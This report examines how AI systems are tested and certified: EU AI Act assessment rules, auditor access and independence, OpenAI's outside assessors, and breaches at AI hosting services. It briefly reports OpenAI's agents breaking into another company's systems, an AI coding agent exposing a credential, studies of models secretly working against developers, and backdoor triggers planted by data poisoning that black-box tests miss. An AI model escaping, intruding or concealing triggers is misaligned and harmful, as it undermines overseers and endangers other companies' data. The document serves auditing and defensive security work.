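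An operator may have a deletion policy even if its sales page doesn't mention one. Mayo may have strict rules on access and deletion that it shows only to customers, and the law may require a certifier to do more than it advertises. Still, it would be unwise to send an operator a model on the assumption that a policy exists.

Public documents also can't show whether an operator follows its own rules. NIST threatens to delete a cheating developer's reports, but that doesn't show how often the agency looks for cheating or whether it has ever found any. Checking that an operator has deleted a model as promised would require access records and an inspection of the backups, and none of these operators offers either to the public. Before handing anything over, the furniture retailer should therefore get in writing a deletion date, a list of who can read its customers' data, and the right to see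 the records of its own test.

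## What laws, standards and testers say about access and independence

The furniture retailer has to negotiate a deletion date because no AI law sets one for tests of shopping chatbots. For some riskier products, European Union law regulates what a tester may see, what it must keep secret and which business ties disqualify it. In the United States, developers and testers settle most of these questions by contract, and the makers of the most advanced models usually have more bargaining power.

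### Which systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups of these. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit checks, education and biometrics (recognising people from their physical features or behaviour). Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, and covers AI that is such a product or a safety component of one. The retailer's chatbot belongs to neither group. Since August 2026 the retailer has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't need a certificate.

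Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers assess most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III themselves, without an outside assessor. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks it against the requirements, keeps the documentation and declares that it complies. Biometric systems are the exception, but their developers may still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements.

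The standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on the quality management systems of AI developers, and were still working on the rest. If the others aren't published in time, developers of biometric software will have to use a notified body, unless the Commission issues its own specifications.

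NIST tests two kinds of face recognition, and Annex III covers identification but not verification. Software that searches a stadium's camera images for banned fans performs remote biometric identification, so it may need assessment by a notified body. Software at a passport gate performs only verification, because it confirms that a traveller matches one photograph.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product law. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements and has the same rights to see data and models as under Annex VII. The 2026 amendments, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow some requirements to be relaxed where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones, so a manufacturer of diagnostic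 software can't yet know everything a notified body will check.

No developer needs an AI Act certificate yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Legal 500 warns companies not to plan on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready. Systems already on the market at the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. A company could therefore launch a system shortly before the deadline and avoid major changes, leaving its customers with a system that nobody had assessed under the Act.

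### The Annex VII procedure

If a company sells the stadium software and has no harmonised standards to apply, it would follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It should also check whether the July 2026 amendments changed any of that procedure. The Act calls the applicant the "provider".

The company files two applications. The first covers its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, develops and tests its products. That application lists the AI systems covered, includes technical documentation for each, and explains how the company will keep its procedures effective. The second asks for an assessment of the technical documentation for the stadium software. The company chooses the notified body, but it must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another one, so it cannot try several assessors at once and keep the most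 lenient.

The notified body first examines the documents. If they don't show whether the training images included enough elderly people, for example, the body can get full access to the data sets the company used for training, validation (tuning the system during development) and testing, but only as far as its task requires. Where appropriate, and subject to security safeguards, it can get this access remotely, through an API or another tool. The images can then stay on the company's server, but if the company runs the tool, it could also see which images the assessor opens.

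The body can also demand more evidence or tests. If the company's own tests don't satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself. Annex VII doesn't specify how, but the body would have to send images to the software and read the results, so it seems to need at least black-box access.

Access to the trained model and its parameters is a last resort. The body must need it to assess compliance, must have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and must give reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. The annex sets no deadline for settling disputes over whether the body has exhausted the alternatives, so a reluctant developer could argue the point for a long time.

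As a result, the assessor knows a lot about how the company built the system but perhaps little about the model itself. The body can read the development records, study the training data and visit the premises before it may inspect the model's weights. By contrast, someone who tests a chatbot over an API can query the model at length without learning what went into it.

If the software complies, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions, any conditions and the data needed to identify the system. A hash would identify the software well, though the annex doesn't require one. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons, and if the training data caused the refusal, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. Detailed reasons are fair to the company but could reveal what a secret test contains. A notified body that reused a secret set of images would have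 to explain a refusal in general terms, such as "misses faces partly covered by scarves", which might not be detailed enough.

An AILuminate grade covers one exact configuration, but an Annex VII certificate can remain valid after updates. The company must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether it needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is more practical for a product with weekly releases, but it relies on the company to recognise which changes matter. The body may catch mistakes during its periodic audits of the company, when it can also retest certified systems.

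### Confidentiality, independence and general-purpose models

The Act also binds the notified body. Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. Notified bodies are often private companies, and it isn't clear that they count as "authorities" under the deletion rule, so it is safer for an applicant to put a deletion date in the contract.

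Article 31 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer it assesses, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor the staff responsible for the assessment may take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. A company that fails with one body can try another, but the second should know about the refusal.

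General-purpose models, such as the language model behind the retailer's chatbot, come under different rules. Article 55 requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to evaluate them, but they may do this themselves. If the information developers provide is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026.

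Sources differ on whether outside assessment of general-purpose models is compulsory. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that the Act's Code of Practice requires independent assessment in certain situations. Both can be correct, because developers choose whether to sign the code. Signing has limited legal benefit. The European Parliament's research service notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

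### What standards ask of laboratories and certifiers

ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. Both belong to the family of standards that Kuch and Kirmes describe, and both are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires them.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that it is competent and impartial and that its results are valid. The laboratory must use suitable methods, identify each test item unambiguously, evaluate measurement uncertainty and make legally enforceable promises of confidentiality. Its records must allow someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original, and must show who changed what. On a hosted AI platform, the hash and the run record could meet these requirements, but after deleting the software, the laboratory could repeat the test only if the retailer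 had kept a copy.

A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 may not design or sell the kind of product it certifies, or advise clients on how to build it. The people who decide whether to grant a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier must also act on changes that affect the certificate, and can suspend or withdraw it. The fully automatic certification that Validaitor advertises would be hard to reconcile with this standard, which calls for at least one person to consider the evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

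ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. Under it, testers plan their tests around the system's risks and document them. This would help an operator justify including requests for customers' addresses among its 1,000 prompts, but the operator would still need to justify a pass mark of 990 separately.

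### American rules and promises

American developers mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders test their most advanced models. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that safety testing depended on their voluntary cooperation, and NPR reported in late September that no law made third-party evaluation compulsory. That can't be true of all AI, because a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, cites research suggesting that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

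State legislators have proposed broader systems. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Bills often change before a vote, so developers should check the current text and status of both, and of Illinois SB 315, before treating any of them as binding. State laws also face federal opposition. Tech Policy Press describes a December 2025 executive order as an attempt to combat state-level AI regulation.

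The federal government's own measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework by August and was inviting developers to take part. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

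| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | What it offers a tester |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VII | Binding from December 2027 for some biometric systems | Documents and data, and the model as a last resort |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | Access to general-purpose models for the Commission and the experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Independent assessment in specified situations |
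| New York City hiring law | Binding | Audits of AI hiring tools |
| Federal cyber tests | Voluntary | Tests of models whose developers accept the invitation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A promise of outside assessment, on terms still to be agreed |

### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. A clean result may only mean that the tester didn't try the right input. A tester who has the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. They can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to reveal. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, data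 and the developer's own test results. Annex VII grants access to much of this material but makes the weights hard to obtain.

Developers answer that deeper access makes theft easier, and nobody can get back a stolen copy of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It reports that its members choose the timing and depth of assessments based on factors such as the model, its use and the assessor's qualifications. The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to small organisations with modest security, but a much weaker one against supervised work on the developer's own machines, where the weights stay in place.

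Working there, however, creates the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe, because the developer may see the test questions. Deeper access could put the hidden test set at greater risk, unless technical safeguards such as secure enclaves can protect both the developer and the tester.

The access a tester needs depends on what the certificate is supposed to show. Black-box access is enough to count how often a model refuses, but not to claim that no hidden trigger can switch those refusals off, so a certificate should state what access the tester had.

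In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. At higher levels they take less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable with present techniques and organisations.

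The scale would stop companies from using the same name for a week of API testing and a long investigation. But readers may still expect more from an "audit" than AAL-1 can deliver, since an auditor at that level has limited means of detecting lies by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and would benefit if audits became routine.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

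OpenAI's recent agreements show how a broad promise of access can narrow once the parties write down the terms. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company already used outside testers, and said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that they had received early and final versions of its o3 model. It had also argued, in a post on external testing, that such assessors protect a company from merely confirming its own views.

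Later that month OpenAI published its principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they centre on the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed its conditions, and would test safeguards with grey-box access. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* also lists dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions as areas to assess. The principles call for competent, independent assessors and transparent methods, but access must respect security and intellectual property. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

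Delaying a report to allow time for repairs is reasonable when the report describes a weakness that criminals could use. But the delay needs a limit, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by continuing to work on the repair.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess OpenAI's largest current run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of trained models. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

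According to OpenAI, assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. This is far more than testers get through an API. But most of the assessors can't talk to employees without permission, as colleagues usually can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects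 to deepen them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's conclusions with care, but the terms for withholding information come from Apollo's own announcement.

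The rules on publication favour the assessors more than those on access do. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

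Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs don't show it, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that the report has a gap, which is better than a silent omission, but they wouldn't know what the engineer said.

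Such terms work only if employees are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an assessor can't account for what employees don't tell them.

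### Time, money and personal ties

Assessors also need time, which developers control. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for evaluations that several organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five days for OpenAI's Astra model and disclosed that it got four. It had to reduce the scope of its work. Too little testing time can keep problems out of a report even if the developer censors nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

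A tester can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It added that this free use, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees, and that some AI company employees work in the same building as METR. These disclosures help readers judge the report, but they don't remove METR's reason to keep developers cooperating.

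Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves a more ordinary commercial conflict. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. Article 31 of the AI Act doesn't apply to this arrangement, but a notified body that also promoted the tools of a company it assessed would have difficulty meeting the article's rules on marketing and consultancy.

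Koivula and Tlaie see the same danger in how the whole field is funded. Many assessors are small enough to depend on a few large clients, and some hold shares in AI companies or may later want to work for one. They cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings towards management, and the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. The comparison supports a concern about incentives, but it doesn't show that any particular AI assessor has softened a report.

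Broader evidence from auditors is scarce. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders of the field. They recommended compulsory independent audits, disclosure of the main findings and accreditation of auditors. Their survey predates the current arrangements with developers of advanced models, so it can't show how often those developers restrict access or delay reports. The recent accounts come from a few organisations, but those from SecureBio and METR are more credible because each disclosed facts that reflect poorly on its own working conditions.

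Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They would also create a body to oversee auditors and explore ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Insurers could also create demand for independent assessments. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would give insurers the evidence they need to price the risks of advanced AI. An insurer that pays for accidents has reason to want strict assessments, although it might care little about harms its policy excludes.

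A single customer has less power over an ordinary hosted platform. The furniture retailer can't dictate terms to NIST or MLCommons, and a platform with hundreds of small customers loses little revenue if one leaves. But commercial platforms still compete for customers, and applicants may prefer the one that certifies most readily. Annex VII stops a company from applying to two notified bodies at once, but the company can still choose which to approach first.

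## Security experiments on shared AI services

A contract can require an operator to protect a model, but it can't show whether the operator's computers would keep out a skilled attacker. Researchers have produced better evidence by attacking or monitoring commercial AI services. None of these services certifies anything, but some run models that customers upload, as an operator does with an uploaded chatbot. Others pass customers' prompts to models on other companies' computers, which also happens when an operator tests a chatbot over an API and the retailer rents the model behind it.

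### Wiz's attacks through uploaded models

In August 2024, two researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, told the Black Hat security conference how they had broken into three AI services: Replicate, SAP AI Core and Hugging Face, where developers share models and data sets. The research took a year, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The team uploaded malicious models to the services. The team's code then escaped the container meant to hold it and reached parts of the services that held other customers' material. Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, said they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code".

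The boundary between customers failed. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told TechTarget that containers are too weak to separate customers, because operators often configure them wrongly and new flaws keep appearing. Wiz reported the weaknesses to the three companies, which fixed them, although TechTarget doesn't describe the repairs. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from alarming results, but the companies worked with it on the repairs, which suggests the weaknesses were real.

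The experiments show what an expert could do, but they don't measure how often criminals had done it. TechTarget mentions one real incident, in June 2024, when Hugging Face detected suspicious activity on its Spaces platform and had to reset keys.

A testing platform shares the riskiest feature of these services, because it runs strangers' software close to other customers' secrets. If a rival of the furniture retailer uploaded a malicious chatbot to a platform built the same way, the chatbot might reach the retailer's model and its customers' addresses. The operator has some advantages over a commercial service, which has to accept new customers quickly and keep its hardware busy. A testing platform can check who its applicants are, make them wait and run their software one at a time. But the platform's hidden prompts are more exposed, because the test gives them to the applicant's software.

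### Malicious files and shared chips

An uploaded model can carry code that attacks a service, because some file formats store instructions as well as numbers. The pickle format, common in the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding a model, and a computer that loads the file follows them, including any harmful ones. According to *AI Supply Chain Security*, a page by the vendor Polygraf AI, the software company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with code that could run arbitrary commands. These are a tiny share of the millions of models in that library, but loading just one could compromise a service.

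The scan an operator runs before loading a model file typically looks for instructions that the scanner's makers consider suspicious, so it can miss a new trick or code it can't unpack. A scan that rejects everything unusual will also reject files from honest applicants. A format such as SafeTensors is safer because it stores the weights as plain numbers, so loading the file runs no code from it.

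Safer formats have not ended attacks through model files. ControlPlane's *Tampered tokenizers an AI supply chain meltdown* describes an attack on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into numbered pieces for the model and turns the model's output back into text. The attack works with SafeTensors and two other common formats, ONNX and GGUF, and the tampering survives further training. A scanner that looks only for code could miss it. If the retailer built its chatbot on a public model, the retailer could unknowingly pass on a tampered tokenizer. The operator's hashes should cover the tokenizer as well as the weights, so nobody can replace it unnoticed after the test.

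An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Polygraf AI cites 2025 research by Anthropic and partners in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, almost regardless of the model's size. The trigger is stored in the model's weights, so a scanner looking for code would not find it. It does not endanger the operator's computers, but a black-box test can miss it.

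Isolation is harder to judge when tenants share a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Whether tenants use a GPU at the same time or in turn, the operator relies on the chip and its driver software to keep their data apart in the GPU's own memory and to erase what earlier tenants leave behind. The Wiz team got out through containers, so the repairs that followed don't show that tenants sharing a GPU are isolated. Even a separate virtual machine gives less protection if it shares a GPU with another tenant's machine. The simplest precaution is to give each applicant a whole chip and clear it after the run. This would be costly for a service with thousands of customers running all day, but a test of 1,000 short prompts needs the chip only briefly.

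By 2026, researchers were still finding much simpler faults in AI services. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Intruder of a million services publicly reachable over the internet. A significant number had no login because the software left it off by default, and some showed users' conversations to any visitor. Intruder called this the most vulnerable software it had investigated. The survey covered only exposed systems, so its results don't describe well-run services. They are a useful warning for small operators that assemble a platform from open-source tools, and for applicants that run the test program on their own servers.

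Attackers are looking for such faults too. Researchers at Wiz set up decoy servers for *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* and watched attackers exploit LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI models through one connection. One flaw made part of the gateway give full access to people whose login had failed. An operator might use such a gateway to reach all its applicants' chatbots, and an intruder there could collect the hidden prompts for every test.

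Experts also consider the protection of running models unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked hardware protection for models in use fourth in importance among security priorities and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. These rankings are opinions, and the paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

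### Nearly two million decoy secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) investigated whether anyone was already reading customers' prompts, whereas Wiz's experiments tested whether an attacker could get in. HD Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Some of these services are only intermediaries. OpenRouter, for example, offers many models through one API and forwards each request to one of many companies that run the models, called inference providers.

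Each prompt contained unique decoys, such as a web address that the team monitored and login keys for an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, Moore put each decoy in only one request to one provider. If somebody later opened the address or tried the keys, the team knew which prompt had leaked and where it had been sent. To identify the intermediary responsible, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which decoys people used.

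The method can prove a leak but can't rule one out, because a thief who copies a prompt without touching the decoy leaves no sign. Moore's count of breached providers is therefore a minimum. It is also not an estimate of how many AI providers leak, and *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* states that the study does not show that all providers disclose conversations.

Dragos found signs of intruders at three or more hosting providers. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent in a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, and tens of thousands of requests to AWS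 used the stolen keys. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly took real customers' prompts as well, because the providers processed them alongside the decoys.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. Moore concluded from this, UA.News reports, that the attackers were copying data as it entered the provider's systems. Deleting every prompt after answering it would not have stopped them.

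Other leaks needed no break-in. In one marketplace, which Dragos has not named, each request goes to the cheapest reseller, and a reseller could read and keep prompts by switching on ordinary logging. The resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community.

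Dragos also found that one Chinese AI developer's systems were opening the web addresses in its prompts. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later told Reuters the developer was MiniMax. An internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the addresses two to three days after the team sent them. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models. The comparison is convincing because it separates the model from the company running it. Weeks later, one address also appeared in a channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

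A stranger has no innocent reason to log in with someone else's key, so a used key is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an opened address. Security software often opens links automatically to check them, and Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to addresses after a request.

### How the companies replied

MiniMax said in November that its security system had logged web addresses from requests that other providers forwarded, and had opened some of the addresses to look for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the addresses and stopped the practice, and had found no evidence of disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined.

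This explanation fits the automatic visits from Singapore but not the address in the Feishu channel, and ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts* notes that MiniMax's statement didn't explain it either. An employee may have posted the address only to ask a colleague about it, but a person would still have seen part of a customer's prompt. MiniMax's statement also didn't cover attempts to download private code mentioned in Moore's prompts, though Moore says it is unclear who made the attempts or whether they succeeded.

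Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data wouldn't be processed in China. It stopped forwarding requests and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent as potentially exposed. Applicants who negotiate only over where a test will run may still have their data exposed, since a server's location doesn't determine who can read its logs.

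OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, that it had notified all potentially affected customers, and that it was adapting Dragos's method for continuous checks.

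Three providers published their own explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
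- Novita said that a wrong setting had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between late May and 11 November.

ENTER.CO identifies these as the three companies that OpenRouter removed, but the identification is unconfirmed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. The three explanations are broadly credible, because each company admitted a fault that could drive customers away. The faults differ so much that no single defence would have prevented all of them.

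### What zero data retention covers

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that in two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention setting. MiniMax's systems opened the addresses in more than half of all the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the setting gave those requests no visible protection.

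The promise failed in two ways. First, an intruder can copy a prompt as it arrives, regardless of what the provider later stores. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, as Constantin reports. Second, MiniMax's own security system stored part of the requests.

Intermediaries weaken the promise further. In Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore says that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first company that receives the request. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, the documentation for another gateway, explains that some operators on its network self-report which provider they use. Tangle can't verify those reports, so it excludes those operators from zero data retention requests.

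OpenRouter has changed its definition of zero data retention. An earlier version of its *Zero Data Retention* said that a provider would not store data "for any period of time". OpenRouter now defines the term as no routine storage after processing. In October 2026 it also announced plans to screen all requests for child sexual abuse material, including those marked zero data retention. The company may keep flagged content for human review and reporting.

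That exception is there for good reasons, but it creates a problem for safety testers. A hidden test set might include requests for such material to check that the chatbot refuses them. The screening could flag these prompts, and someone outside the operator's organization might then read and keep them. An operator that sends such prompts over an API should ask beforehand how each company on the route handles flagged content.

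### Hidden prompts on the way to an applicant

Suppose the furniture retailer rents its language model through a router. The operator sends 1,000 hidden prompts to the retailer's server, which adds the retailer's instructions and passes them to the router. The router picks a hosting provider, which may forward them to another company. Each company along the way can read the full prompt and reply, and the retailer may not know who all these companies are. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Moore's team mapped about 2,000 routes and found that hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify.

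A test of this size could be over in an hour. In the largest breach, the attackers took everything that Dragos sent during a few short periods and apparently little outside them, so they could have taken the entire hidden set or none of it, depending on when the test ran. If the operator spread the prompts over several days, attackers would be less likely to get the whole set but more likely to get some of it.

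The attackers in Moore's study were after passwords and keys, which a test made up of requests a chatbot should refuse doesn't contain. The study doesn't show that anybody stole test questions. A company that logs prompts and later trains on them seems a more realistic threat to a hidden test set. Cybernews lists training among the common reasons AI providers store prompts. Moore's decoys were not designed to detect such training, because a model can learn from a prompt without anyone using the key inside it.

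An operator can reduce the number of parties able to read the test prompts by setting rules for how they are routed. It could require the applicant to name every company that will handle the prompts, fix the choice of provider for the duration of the test, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Dragos considers connecting directly to the company that provides the service the least exposed option short of running the model oneself, though that company can still suffer a breach or share data under an agreement. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for running models locally costs $6,950, a modest sum for an operator that tests many chatbots built on open models.

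### Defences and their limits

The table matches common defences to the failures in these experiments.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate virtual machine for each applicant | An uploaded model escapes from its container and reaches other tenants | Flaws in the software that separates the machines; shared GPUs; a cloud provider that can read memory, unless special hardware prevents it |
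| No outgoing network | Uploaded software sends out the hidden prompts or another applicant's model | Prompts concealed in replies, error messages or scores |
| File formats that cannot run code | A model file runs commands when the operator loads it | Tampered tokenizers; hidden triggers in the weights; harmful code supplied alongside the model |
| Short-lived credentials | Someone finds an old key and uses it | Use of a stolen key before it expires |
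| Decoy secrets | Someone reads confidential data without the operator noticing | Copying by anyone who never uses the decoy |

Blocking network access is the best protection for hidden prompts against a malicious upload. It also restrains an AI system that tries to escape on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. But an operator can't use this defence when testing a chatbot over an API, because the prompts have to leave the operator's computers. The operator can still block every destination except the applicant's server, which protects its other data but not the prompts once they reach that server.

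An incident at Elon Musk's company xAI shows the value of short-lived credentials. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reported that an employee had left a key in a public code repository. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some apparently built on data from SpaceX and Tesla. A key that expired after a day would have stopped working by early March, even if nobody acted on the warning.

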